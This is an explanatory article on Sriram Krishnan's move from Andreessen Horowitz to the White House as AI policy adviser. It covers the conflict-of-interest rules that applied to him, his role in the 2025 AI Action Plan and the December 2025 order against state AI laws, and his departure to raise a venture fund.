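# Sriram Krishnan's move from Andreessen Horowitz to the White House as AI policy adviser

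## Who Krishnan is, the firm he left and the post he took

Sriram Krishnan is an Indian-born American technology executive and investor who served as the White House's senior policy adviser on artificial intelligence (AI) from January 2025 to the end of June 2026. He came to the post from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Silicon Valley venture-capital firm that buys stakes in young private companies. He was a general partner there, a senior role that involves choosing investments and sharing in the profits.

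Krishnan had at most eight weeks between the two jobs, and possibly only three, as accounts of his last day at the firm vary between late November and the end of December. On 27 November 2024, Bloomberg's *Krishnan to Leave Andreessen, Talks With Musk on Future Role* (2024) confirmed that he was leaving and had talked with Elon Musk about joining Musk's drive to cut federal spending. On 22 December President-elect Donald Trump named him to the AI post instead, and he took office with the new administration on 20 January 2025.

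Such a move is an example of the revolving door, the movement of people between an industry and the government bodies that make policy for it. The term covers lawful, ordinary career changes. Critics worry that an official will favor former colleagues or people he hopes to work with next. The standard defense is that government needs staff who understand the technology, and that most such people work in the industry. Another example on Trump's technology team was Michael Kratsios, the incoming science adviser, who had been a managing director at the AI data company Scale AI until January 2025, according to the financial disclosure in ProPublica's *Michael Kratsios*. Krishnan has since returned to the industry, and by October 2026 he was reportedly raising his own venture fund.

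### From consumer software to crypto investing

Krishnan spent most of his career building consumer products. He moved from India to Seattle in 2007 to work for Microsoft, where he joined the team behind the cloud-computing service Windows Azure and wrote a programming book about it. At Facebook he created the Audience Network, which places advertisements in other companies' apps, and at Snap he built another advertising business. At Twitter he led the teams in charge of the home timeline, search and the experience of new users. He joined a16z in 2021, shortly after he and his wife, the entrepreneur Aarthi Ramamurthy, drew national press coverage by hosting Musk on their online talk show.

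Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in 2022, and Krishnan, still a partner at a16z, helped him rework the company. The firm invested $400 million in the deal, according to American Kahani's *Trump Appoints Internet Entrepreneur Sriram Krishnan as Senior Policy Advisor*, and Bloomberg reported that Krishnan worked on the investment. In 2023 he opened the firm's London office, its first outside the United States.

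Very little of this was AI investing. When he left, Bloomberg described his investments as blockchain and consumer companies. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile from a group that tracks corporate influence on government, says he was on a team that invested in social media and that the London office backed blockchain and crypto firms. An interview that CoinDesk published around the time the office opened covered British crypto, decentralized social media and combining AI with blockchain.

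Only the biographies from his time in government list AI first. Milken Institute's *Sriram Krishnan*, a conference speaker's page, describes the London office as focusing on "AI and crypto", and a later version of the page keeps the phrase. Press coverage in 2023 had already mentioned AI among the fields the office would cover. Still, a fair description of him in late 2024 would be a consumer-internet and crypto investor with an interest in AI.

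### How a venture firm pays its partners

A partner's own deals are a poor guide to what he stands to gain, because of the way venture firms share out their profits.

The firm raises a fund from outside investors, typically pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families. The general partners use it to buy stakes in perhaps several dozen start-ups, then wait, often for ten years or more, for the companies to go public or be bought. Most of the stakes fail or return little, and a few very large successes usually produce most of the gain.

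The managers charge the outside investors a yearly fee, commonly around 2% of the fund, which pays for salaries and offices whether or not the investments do well. They also keep a share of the profits, commonly 20%, called carried interest, which is where the large fortunes come from. For example, if a fund gained $1 billion, the managers would keep $200 million and the outside investors would keep $800 million. A partner entitled to 2% of the managers' share would receive $4 million.

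In that arrangement, the partner's 2% applies to the whole fund. A partner who worked on crypto start-ups would also profit from an AI company that a colleague had picked, and every $100 million the fund gained would bring him another $400,000. Firms differ in how they divide the managers' share, and some give more to the partner who found the deal.

Partners usually earn their right to carried interest in steps over several years, a process called vesting, and may keep the vested part after leaving the firm. The payments can arrive long afterwards, when the companies the fund invested in are sold, so a former partner can still have a financial stake in the fund.

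Venture capital partners rarely used to resign. Bloomberg's *Venture Capital Partners Are Leaving Big Firms in Droves* (2024) describes the role as "supposed to be a job for life" and counts Krishnan among dozens of investors who quit or lost their positions that year during a long downturn for start-ups. His departure from a16z is therefore weak evidence that he planned to enter government, though his talks with Musk show that he had public work in mind by late November.

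### The post and the people around it

Trump placed the job at the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), part of the Executive Office of the President, the group of bodies that serve the president directly. Congress created OSTP in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology, according to Ballotpedia's *Office of Science and Technology Policy*. The office advises and coordinates, and its *2026 Chief Freedom of Information Act Officer Annual Report* (2026) refers to its "small size as an agency". An adviser there cannot issue regulations, so his influence depends on drafting documents for the president and getting larger departments to follow the same policy.

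In announcing the appointment, Trump said Krishnan would work on keeping America's lead in AI and would "help shape and coordinate AI policy across Government", including with the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside experts and officials. The same announcement covered three other appointments, including Kratsios as OSTP director, and Trump presented all four people as a team working with David Sacks, according to Nextgov's *Trump announces more tech policy team members* (2024).

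Sacks, a technology investor, was already the White House AI and crypto czar. In *Statement by President-elect Donald J. Trump*, Trump (2024) had assigned him to guide the administration's policy in both fields. *If White House employees are working for free*, from the watchdog group CREW, noted that Sacks took no salary and reportedly served as a special government employee, a temporary official with looser disclosure rules.

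Krishnan therefore had two seniors, Kratsios and Sacks. Kratsios ran the office to which Trump had assigned Krishnan, and the two seniors were to chair PCAST together, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025). Krishnan seems to have worked more closely with Sacks. According to the Revolving Door Project, Krishnan later disclosed that Sacks had recruited him. His message of thanks on the day of the announcement named Sacks and Trump but not Kratsios. In June 2026, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) called Sacks and Krishnan "key architects" of the administration's AI agenda.

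The evidence points to OSTP as Krishnan's formal employer, although his title, senior White House policy adviser, suggests the White House Office, the president's immediate staff. The staff list that the White House (2025) sent to Congress, correct as of 1 July 2025, includes Sacks, at a salary of $0, and people on loan from other agencies, but not Krishnan or Kratsios. Krishnan's absence fits employment at OSTP, whose staff the list does not cover, but does not prove it. The distinction matters because OSTP must answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act, and received 239 in fiscal year 2025, while the president's immediate staff is exempt.

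Krishnan may have moved to the National Economic Council, the White House body that coordinates economic policy, in 2026. In late March, officials told Axios that he was taking a position there, according to the summary in Ben's Bites' *Inside David Sacks' new role shaping Trump's AI agenda*. Sacks was stepping back from daily work at about the same time. The move is plausible, since the council's Ryan Baasch had worked with both men on AI legislation. However, no official document confirms it, and Axios's June article gave Baasch's office but not Krishnan's. The next annual staff list will cover council staff but is unlikely to help, because Krishnan left on 30 June, one day before the list is normally drawn up.

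### What he has said about AI

Before he took office, Krishnan's public comments were mostly about social media and crypto. In a 2023 newspaper column, he predicted that decentralized services would give people many more online spaces to choose from. *Trump taps Sriram Krishnan for AI advisor role*, an article on his appointment, relied on his earlier remarks about decentralization, AI ethics and data sharing for clues to future policy. The positions he is now known for date from his time in government.

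The first is that the United States is in "an existential race with China", as he put it at a Politico conference in September 2025. At an Axios event the same week, he said that market share would decide the winner. These ideas seem to conflict, because many people who speak of an existential race mean a contest to build the most powerful system first, and on that view selling advanced chips to a rival is dangerous. If market share decides the race, selling chips is how a country wins. Asked at the Politico event about allowing exports to China, Krishnan answered that "we want to make sure that our ecosystem has market share", as the Revolving Door Project quotes him.

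He also wanted the government to stay out of American technology companies' way. "Let them cook", he said, using slang for leaving capable people alone to work. He was quoting Sacks, though people have associated the phrase with him since.

Krishnan said of state laws, "We don't want California to set the rules for AI across the country." In December 2025 he attended the signing of an executive order against state AI regulation and said it would protect companies from "onerous state laws". Taken alone, this is an argument about who should regulate, since a strict federal law would also spare companies from fifty different sets of rules.

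His comments on Europe go further, because they concern how much regulation there should be at all. The European Union's AI Act puts heavier duties on riskier AI systems. At a summit in India in 2026, Krishnan said the EU should be "less focused on governance and less focused on doomerism", a dismissive term for fears that AI will end in catastrophe. Around the time he left office, he added that under Trump "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve drugs before companies can sell them. That was a bold forecast in the summer of 2026, because in June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had imposed export controls on the AI company Anthropic that Axios described as "effectively creating a licensing regime".

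### The dispute over his appointment

The loudest objections to Krishnan in December 2024 came from Trump's supporters and were about immigration.

The activist Laura Loomer and anonymous far-right accounts began attacking Krishnan on X within days of the announcement. They mainly cited a post he had written on 14 November, before he had any government role, which said that anything to "remove country caps for green cards / unlock skilled immigration would be huge". A green card grants permanent residence. In the main categories, American law limits people born in any one country to about 7% of the green cards issued each year, so skilled workers from India, who apply in very large numbers, can wait decades. Lifting the caps would shorten the wait for Indians and lengthen it for some others, but would not by itself raise the total number of green cards. The phrase "unlock skilled immigration"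 was vaguer and could be read as a call for more immigration overall.

His critics read it that way. One widely circulated post called him an "Indian foreign national who wants to increase legal immigration". In fact, Krishnan had been an American citizen since 2016. Others tied him to the H-1B visa, which lets employers hire foreign workers in specialist occupations. *Trump Names Nominees for OSTP and DOD R&D* (McKenzie, 2024) also reported that he favored greatly expanding access to it. The November post does not mention H-1B visas, and Axios' *What to know about Sriram Krishnan, whose AI appointment sparked MAGA outrage* (2024) pointed out that Krishnan had come to the country on a different visa, for transfers within a company. Axios attributed the anger to anti-Indian racism as well as to his views.

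Venture capitalists and the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna quickly defended him. Schwartz (2025) noted in *An ugly debate over immigration reveals cracks in the fragile Trump coalition* that Musk and Sacks were also born abroad and had drawn no comparable outcry. The dispute included a serious argument about whether H-1B visas bring in rare talent or cheap labor, and Senator Bernie Sanders, from the left, took the second view. Trump appeared to side with his technology backers, saying that the country needed "smart people", and the appointment stood.

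The quarrel got most of the attention paid to the appointment. When Krishnan announced in June 2026 that he was leaving, The American Conservative's *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration* still mentioned his support for skilled immigration in its subheading, and his years at a16z only in passing in the text.

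## Conflict-of-interest rules on entering and leaving government, and what is known of his case

Krishnan's finances attracted far less attention than his views on immigration, although federal criminal law covered only the finances. The one official record about them to come to light shows that he obtained two certificates of divestiture, which give officials a tax break when they sell assets to avoid a conflict of interest. His financial disclosure report has not surfaced, nor has any ethics agreement or waiver. The public therefore cannot tell what he owned, what he sold, or whether he kept a share of Andreessen Horowitz's future profits.

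### What counts as a conflict of interest

Under section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, a federal criminal law, an official has a conflict of interest when he takes part in a government matter that can affect his own finances or finances the law treats as his. A violation has several elements, and all of them must be present for there to be a crime.

The law applies only if the official takes part "personally and substantially". Recommendations and "the rendering of advice" count as taking part under the statute, so an adviser who never signs a decision can still break the law. Merely being copied on emails does not count.

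His work must also concern a particular matter. The statute's examples include contracts, claims, investigations and applications. Regulations from the Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which oversees executive-branch ethics rules, extend the term to matters focused on a distinct and identifiable class, such as one industry. They exclude broad policies aimed at a large and varied group of people.

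The matter must have a "direct and predictable effect" on the financial interest, a phrase that comes from OGE's regulations and does not appear in section 208. This requires a close causal link and a real possibility of gain or loss. Even a small gain counts, unless one of OGE's exemptions for minor holdings applies. A benefit that reaches the official only because the whole economy improves does not count.

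Finally, the official must know of the interest. Besides his own interests, the law covers those of his spouse, his minor children, his business partners, any organization he serves as an officer or employee, and anyone with whom he is negotiating about a future job. It does not cover a former employer's interests, so for someone who has left a venture firm, section 208 matters mainly if he still has a stake in its funds.

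The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five years for a willful violation.

### Selling, stepping aside or getting a waiver

An official with a conflicting interest can sell it, stay out of the matter or obtain a waiver.

A sale solves the problem completely, but carried interest is hard to sell because it has no public market and the fund's contracts usually restrict transfers. Selling any asset that has risen in value can also bring a large tax bill, which is why Congress created the certificate of divestiture. An official who gets one before selling can postpone the capital gains tax by reinvesting the proceeds in US government debt or diversified funds within 60 days. The Office of Government Ethics (2025) set out those terms in a certificate for Mike Huckabee, the ambassador to Israel. On a gain of $1 million, an official in the top bracket could postpone about $200,000 in federal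 tax. The Office of Government Ethics' *Certificates of Divestiture for Conflicting Property Held in a Legal Entity* (2025) gives agencies guidance on assets that an official holds through a limited liability company or sells privately, as investors in start-ups often do.

Recusal, or stepping aside, costs the official nothing but deprives his office of his advice. An ethics agreement on the Office of Government Ethics website, signed by a nominee for chief technology officer at OSTP, contains the standard promise not to take part personally and substantially in any particular matter known to have a direct and predictable effect on the nominee's own finances. An AI adviser with stakes across the AI industry could keep that promise only by giving up much of his job.

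A waiver lets an official keep an asset and still work on matters that could affect its value. He must first disclose the interest in full to the official responsible for his appointment, who then decides in writing whether it is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect his integrity. The U.S. Code requires the agency to release a copy of the waiver on request, possibly with parts removed, but doesn't require the agency to publish it. The president has delegated the power to grant waivers: agency heads hold it for their agencies, and the White House counsel holds it for the president's immediate staff. A waiver for an adviser at OSTP would therefore normally come from OSTP's director.

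A separate rule, section 2635.502 of the federal ethics regulations, deals with loyalty to a former employer, whether or not money is at stake. The Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships* (2025) gives the official text. An official has a "covered relationship" with a former employer for one year after leaving, according to an Office of Government Ethics guide for agencies. During that year he should stay out of any matter in which the old employer is a party or represents one, if a reasonable person would question his impartiality, unless his agency authorizes him to take part. The rule applies only to matters with specific parties, such as a contract or a lawsuit, and the penalty for a breach is workplace discipline, not prison.

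Krishnan's one-year period ended between late November and the end of December 2025, depending on when he left a16z. Under President Biden, appointees also signed a pledge to stay off issues involving their former clients or lobbying topics for two years, according to ProPublica. Trump canceled the order that required the pledge on 20 January 2025, the day Krishnan took office.

### Three tasks for a former partner

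A hypothetical adviser left a venture firm with vested carried interest worth $4 million in a fund that owns shares in several AI companies. As in the earlier example, his share is $400,000 for every $100 million the fund gains.

Suppose the White House asks him to help write a national AI strategy. If the strategy raised the value of the fund's companies by $500 million, he would be $2 million richer. He could still work on it lawfully, because a plan that affects schools, hospitals, factories and the armed forces as well as AI companies is probably not a particular matter. The size of his gain would not change this, because the law applies only to particular matters. A single proposal within the strategy could be a particular matter, for example if it concerned subsidies for a handful of chip makers.

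If he helps draft a rule requiring safety tests from developers of the largest AI models, that rule is a particular matter because those developers form a distinct class. If the fund owns one of them, the rule directly changes that company's costs, and he must sell, step aside or get a waiver. If the fund owns only businesses that buy AI services, the effect on him may be too indirect to count. The one-year rule on former employers does not apply in either case, because the safety rule has no specific parties.

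A government contract with a company the fund owns is the easiest case. If the contract added $50 million to the company's value and the fund owned the whole company, the adviser would gain $200,000, and section 208 would bar him from working on the contract while he kept his stake. The one-year rule might not apply, because it requires his old firm to be a party to the contract or to represent the company, and owning shares does not by itself make the firm either one.

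The law is therefore strict about the $200,000 but may not apply to the $2 million. There is a good reason for this gap. Nearly every official has a house, a pension or savings that broad policies affect, so a stricter law would leave almost nobody to write tax policy. That reason is much weaker when an official's wealth is concentrated in the industry a broad policy is meant to help.

The AI Action Plan, the national strategy of July 2025, looks most like the first task. Krishnan also did work closer to the third. He was part of a team that helped persuade Google, Microsoft and xAI to give the government early access to their models for testing, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in PYMNTS's *Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishan Departs*. Agreements with three named companies are likely to count as particular matters. His old firm, a16z, had invested in xAI in 2024, when he was a partner.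 Whether section 208 restricted him depends on whether he still had a stake in a fund that held xAI shares, whether the agreement could affect their value, and whether he had a waiver. None of those facts is public.

### What the records show about Krishnan

An Office of Government Ethics (OGE) index lists the two certificates, 2025-037 and 2025-038, under "Krishnan, Sriram" at OSTP, which is further evidence that OSTP was his formal employer. Huckabee's certificate, number 76, is dated 22 April 2025. If OGE numbers certificates in order, Krishnan received his by then, within about three months of taking office.

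OGE issues a certificate only when a sale is reasonably necessary to comply with the ethics rules, so ethics officials had concluded that Krishnan or his immediate family should sell at least one asset. The index does not name it. It could have been an interest in an a16z fund or, just as easily, shares from one of his earlier jobs at technology companies. Anyone can request the certificates with a form, and each normally has an attachment listing the assets and quantities. A certificate does not prove that a sale took place.

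Krishnan probably filed a public financial disclosure report, because the law requires most political appointees and senior officials to do so. The report would provide much more information, including assets in broad ranges of value, a spouse's holdings, recent trades, outside positions and continuing agreements with former employers, where any retained carried interest should appear.

Krishnan's ethics records would be hard to find for ordinary reasons. The online collection of the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) consists mainly of records for officials whose posts need Senate confirmation, and his did not. For most others, OGE's *Who Files, Where They File, and How to Access Their Documents* directs the public to the official's own agency. The White House's *Public Disclosures* page offers waivers and reports for the White House Office, which is separate from the Office of Science and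 Technology Policy. NOTUS found reports and stock sales that were missing from that page until its reporters asked about them, and the White House said it updates the page on an "intermittent" basis.

ProPublica's *Trump Team Financials*, the largest public collection of appointees' financial disclosures, covers 1,573 people, including Kratsios, who needed Senate confirmation. No entry for Krishnan has been found there. Reporters had to request lower-level appointees' records from individual agencies, and did not receive them for about 1,200 people.

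The missing ethics agreement is even less informative. Such letters are standard for Senate nominees, but an adviser who needs no confirmation may deal with the same issues privately with ethics staff. OSTP could likewise have an unpublished waiver. The Revolving Door Project had good reason to report any violation it knew of, and its profile of Krishnan alleges none. But the profile does not cite his disclosure report either, so the lack of an allegation is not evidence that he complied.

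Disclosure would not settle everything, since first versions of these reports can omit important items. According to NOTUS, the original report of Vince Haley, who ran the Domestic Policy Council, left out his $245,675 salary from Trump's 2024 campaign. OGE can refuse to certify a faulty report but has little power to punish anyone. Trump removed its director early in 2025, and the office still had none when ProPublica published its database in 2026.

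### How Kupor and Sacks handled theirs

Scott Kupor, a longtime a16z managing partner, also left the firm for government. In July 2025 he became director of the Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for the federal workforce. He gave up managing positions in 32 funds but remained a passive investor in 38, so he could receive returns without choosing investments. He also forfeited his unvested carried interest. The OGE index lists three certificates of divestiture for him, numbers 190, 191 and 219.

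So it was possible to leave a16z without cutting every financial tie to it. Krishnan may have had similar terms, but Kupor's case doesn't prove that he did. Kupor's agency deals mostly with hiring, pay and benefits, and rarely makes decisions about particular technology companies. The same 38 investments would have created far more conflicts for someone advising on AI every week.

Sacks kept investments in the fields he oversaw. He was a special government employee, a status that limits an official to 130 days of work a year, but section 208 expressly covers such employees. The White House gave him two waivers, one for crypto and one for AI. According to the crypto waiver of March 2025, Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, had already sold more than $200 million of crypto-related investments, of which $85 million was directly his. The White House judged the remaining holdings too small to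 affect his integrity.

Critics objected that Sacks was still shaping policy for companies he partly owned. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he had kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. CREW complained that some special government employees never have to file public reports, which makes their conflicts hard to measure, and called on Congress to close the loopholes. Sacks dismissed the Times article as a "nothing burger". His spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules and that government service had cost him money.

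The number of investments is a poor measure of the conflict, because many venture stakes are tiny and almost any software company had some tie to AI by 2025. The critics have a stronger case about the waivers, because the White House decided whether to grant them and wanted Sacks in the job. Officials who grant waivers may also weigh an interest against the person's total wealth, so a stake that would disqualify an ordinary official can look minor for a very rich one.

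Still, Sacks's waivers are public, and people can argue about their reasoning. With Krishnan there is nothing comparable to argue about.

### Leaving for a new fund

Krishnan announced on 6 June 2026 that he would leave at the end of the month. In his post, he gave few details of his plans. He named energy, data centers and wider access to AI as problems for the United States and its allies, and wrote, "I plan on building institutions that help tackle some of those challenges", according to NTD's *Former Musk Adviser Sriram Krishnan Leaving White House AI Role* (2026). Sacks said that he would continue as an "outside adviser" to the administration, according to the Revolving Door Project.

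In October, The Information reported that Krishnan was raising about $500 million for a venture fund that would invest in AI companies. On the usual terms, the managers of a fund that size would keep $100 million if it doubled its money. Such a fund's returns will depend partly on energy, chip and AI policies that Krishnan worked on in government.

The law does not prevent him from making those investments. Section 207 of title 18 of the U.S. Code (*Bribery, Graft, and Conflicts of Interest*, 2018) restricts what former officials may say to the government on behalf of others.

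A permanent ban prevents a former official from trying to influence the government for someone else on any matter with specific parties in which he took part personally and substantially. If the model-testing agreement with Microsoft is such a matter, Krishnan can never lobby for Microsoft about it. A two-year ban covers matters with specific parties that were pending under the official's responsibility during his last year in government, even if he did not work on them. Neither ban applies to a broad strategy like the AI Action Plan, because it has no specific parties.

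For one year after leaving, senior officials also may not contact their former agency on behalf of anyone else seeking official action, whatever the subject. The law treats the whole Executive Office of the President as one agency for this purpose. If the ban applies to Krishnan, it covers the White House as well as OSTP until the end of June 2027. Whether it applies depends on his pay and type of appointment, which are not public. For the same year, officials covered by the ban also may not represent foreign governments or advise them on how to influence the U.S. government.

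These rules don't stop a former official from buying shares in an AI company the day after he leaves government, privately telling its founders how the White House makes decisions, or sending a colleague to meet officials in his place.

The rules on seeking work are stricter while an official is still in office. Section 208 bars an official from taking part in particular matters that affect anyone with whom he is negotiating about a job. It does not clearly cover an official who is starting his own fund, because the fund's investors are not exactly his employers. No public record shows when Krishnan first discussed the fund or with whom, so it is unclear whether the question arose.

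The rules that apply to Krishnan as an outside adviser depend on whether he has a formal appointment. If he gives informal advice as a private citizen, he does not have to file disclosure reports, and section 208 does not apply to him even while he raises money to invest in AI. Section 207 would still apply if he spoke on behalf of a company, although a general conversation about AI policy can help a company without mentioning it. If he has a formal part-time appointment like the one Sacks held, section 208 applies in full. The administration has not made any such appointment public.

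## What Krishnan did on the AI Action Plan and later policies

Krishnan helped shape the AI Action Plan of July 2025, but he did not sign it, and his colleague Dean Ball wrote most of the text. Krishnan also had a part in the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, according to press reports and his own account. The evidence for his role in the other policies that people credit to him is weaker.

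### How the White House made the plan

Three days after taking office, Trump signed an order giving three officials 180 days to write a plan for keeping America's "global AI dominance". The order lists them by office (Federal Register, 2025): the president's science adviser (Kratsios), the special adviser for AI and crypto (Sacks) and the national security adviser, a post Secretary of State Marco Rubio held by the time they finished. The plan came out on 23 July, one day after the deadline.

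The government asked the public for ideas on 6 February, in the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). It accepted comments until 15 March and received a little over 10,000. Ball read many of them and found that they varied widely in value. He learned a lot from some specific proposals on power for data centers, and dairy farmers' groups raised points he would never have thought of, though the plan has no section on agriculture.

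Kratsios had recruited Ball, a think-tank researcher with a newsletter on AI policy, after the election, as Ball recounts in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*. Ball joined OSTP in mid-April 2025, according to MeriTalk, and left in August. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, his fullest account of the work, he said that OSTP got the lead role within days of the inauguration and that for most of the process "I personally held the pen." The person who holds the pen in government collects comments from other agencies and decides between them when they conflict.

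About 75% of the final text existed by late April, when Ball had been in the job for roughly two weeks. He explained that he had done most of his research before joining. Colleagues who had been there since January, including Krishnan, may also have had material ready for him, but this is unclear from Ball's account.

Getting agencies to agree took most of the remaining time. Ball sent each agency only the passages that concerned it, which reduced the risk of leaks and kept officials from rewriting one another's sections. He compared this to running 20 to 40 separate negotiations at once. Offices inside the White House saw the whole plan about a month before publication, while the agencies saw it only at the very end. Ball also used AI to simulate the objections agencies might raise.

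### What the plan recommends

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has three parts, covering innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. It makes more than 90 nonbinding recommendations to federal agencies. Ball called it a "should" document because it contains no orders and relies on powers and money that agencies already had.

The plan lets developers decide whether to publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and asks the government to create "a supportive environment" for them. It supports these models partly because start-ups can build on them without depending on one supplier, and partly because models that spread widely could become global standards. The practical steps are modest. Agencies should help create a market where start-ups and academics can buy computing power without signing long contracts, and should encourage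 smaller businesses to use open models.

The recommendations on data centers and power are more concrete. Federal law normally requires an environmental review before the government approves a large project. The plan calls for new exemptions from this review for data centers, faster permits under the clean air and water laws, and the use of federal land. For electricity, it proposes keeping existing power plants open longer, upgrading transmission lines and connecting new sources, including geothermal and nuclear plants. Ball said he had deliberately played down federal land because he did not think a shortage of land was slowing construction.

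The administration wanted to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software while denying advanced chips to adversaries. Under the plan, the Commerce Department was to invite groups of companies to propose such packages, look into using location features on chips to detect smuggling, and restrict more of the parts used in chip-making machines. The plan does not specify which chips American companies may sell to China.

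The AI Action Plan devotes only a few lines to state laws. It recommends that agencies with money to spend on AI consider a state's "regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make the money less effective. It also recommends that the Federal Communications Commission examine whether state AI laws interfere with the commission's duties. But the plan promises not to interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation.

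The plan's main recommendation for the most advanced ("frontier") models is that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, work with developers to test whether a model could help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The plan does not require any developer to submit a model for testing. It also covers research into how models work, secure data centers for military and intelligence use, and tests of Chinese models for censorship and hidden weaknesses. It is stricter about synthetic DNA. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to use suppliers that screen orders and customers, and the government would enforce this rather than rely on voluntary assurances.

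### Who wrote it

"Author" can mean someone who signed the plan, drafted it, directed the work or promoted the result.

The document names Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio. In Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan*, a post from the day of publication, Ball also named those three as the authors and did not mention that he had written the text himself. In government, staff normally write and their superiors sign. We can therefore infer little about how much Krishnan did from the absence of his name, since Ball's is missing too.

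Ball has the best claim to having drafted the plan. He described the drafting in detail soon after leaving, and said in *Navigating AI Policy* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025) that OSTP had brought him in largely to lead it. The Revolving Door Project says Krishnan was involved in drafting the plan but does not identify any passage as his.

Krishnan's description of his role in the AI Action Plan best fits directing the work. In his farewell post, reproduced in ANI's *White House AI Adviser Krishnan to Step Down* (2026), he took credit for "architecting and publishing" the plan and helping to carry it out. The article also cites a Washington Post report that he helped design it. Fortune (2025) credited him and Sacks with producing it.

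Other outlets left Krishnan out. Good Morning America's *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China* (2025) credited Sacks and OSTP, and Edwards (2025), in *White House unveils sweeping plan to “win” global AI race through deregulation*, credited Kratsios and Sacks. Ball never mentions Krishnan in his long account to Statecraft, where he calls Kratsios his boss. When Ball left government, he did thank Krishnan by name, listing him after Kratsios and Sacks.

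The most likely explanation is that Krishnan worked on priorities with Sacks, to whom he was closest, while Ball wrote for Kratsios. This would explain both Krishnan's claim and Ball's silence, but no document confirms it. The biographies that call Krishnan an author or "key architect", such as the Milken Institute's, add almost no evidence, because speakers usually supply or approve such texts.

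Krishnan clearly promoted the plan. He discussed it with the investors Elad Gil and Sarah Guo in Conviction's *America's Plan to Dominate the Full AI Stack with Sriram Krishnan*. The description credits him with helping to write the plan but wrongly calls it an executive order. At the Politico conference in September 2025, he summarized the plan as three aims: building the energy supply and data centers that AI needs, giving American companies the resources to lead, and getting the world to use American technology instead of Chinese. He was still explaining it in 2026 at the Hill & Valley Forum, a gathering of technology investors and politicians.

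### How people received the plan

Critics mainly argued that the plan favored the biggest technology companies, which would get faster permits and lighter regulation while the public lived with the results. A coalition of labor, consumer and environmental groups published a rival "People's AI Action Plan". The administration's answer is in its own plan's introduction, which quotes Vice President JD Vance as arguing that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents", because large companies can afford to comply and small ones cannot.

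Vance's argument fits some parts of the plan better than others. Start-ups benefit from open-weight models and cheaper access to computing power, but easier permits most benefit the few companies that can afford to build the largest data centers.

Many people who worry about AI risk liked the plan more than they had expected. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, found it careful and well informed, and complained mostly that its provisions lacked "sufficient teeth". Ball had expected much harsher reviews. He said the good reception helped inside government because agencies became more eager to be associated with the plan.

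Agencies have acted on parts of the plan. In September 2025, the Energy Department invited proposals for AI data centers on federal land at the Idaho National Laboratory. In November, Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research, another of the plan's themes. Ball warned that carrying out the plan would be harder than writing it, and OSTP had only 25 or 30 staff when he left.

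### The order against state AI laws

Limiting state AI laws proved much harder than writing a strategy. In mid-2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing such laws for years, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. The plan came out three weeks later with mild wording about funding. Mowshowitz warned at the time that its approach to state rules "could become extreme".

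On 11 December 2025 Trump signed a much more aggressive order. He told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. He also told Sacks and Kratsios to propose a law setting a single national standard.

The order could not cancel any state law by itself. Preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, requires an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation. The president can only sue, withhold money where the law lets him, and ask Congress to act.

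Critics objected that Trump was trying to do by decree what the Senate had rejected almost unanimously, and that people would lose protection because no federal law existed to replace the state rules. The administration answered that companies could not reasonably follow fifty sets of rules and that it wanted a national standard. The second objection is hard to answer, since the task force could start suing at once while a national standard had to wait for Congress.

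Krishnan was one of the technology advisers who helped draft the order, according to the Washington Post report that ANI cites. The Revolving Door Project also says he helped draft it. He attended the signing, and that month Trump said of Krishnan that "without him, things on AI would not function well". The remark fits the other reports, though presidents often praise staff generously. There is no drafter's account like Ball's to show who wrote what.

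The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026. Later that year the White House published the National AI Policy Framework, a set of recommendations to Congress. The Revolving Door Project says that Krishnan helped draft the framework and that its priorities are similar to the Action Plan's.

His own claim is narrower. His farewell post mentions the "National AI Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence executive order". This must mean the December order, because *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the White House's official list, calls that order "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for AI". The similar names make it easy to credit him with the wrong document. He also described the order there as the basis for working with Congress "this year", so he still regarded the legislation as unfinished in June 2026. State AI laws remain in force unless Congress overrides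 them or a court blocks them.

### "Woke AI", exports and early access to models

Trump signed three AI orders on the day the Action Plan came out. One sped up permits for data centers, another promoted exports, and the best known was "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under that order, agencies should buy only language models whose developers make them truthful and ideologically neutral. It covers only government purchases, but a company that offers one model to all its customers may change it for everyone. The government's budget office issued detailed guidance in December 2025.

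Press reports in July 2025 linked Krishnan to the "woke AI" order, but he left it out of his farewell list of accomplishments from 2025, and the Revolving Door Project does not credit him with it. Ball said his team had handled agency comments on all the orders that accompanied the plan. Krishnan may well have supported or worked on this one, but the evidence is weaker than for the December order.

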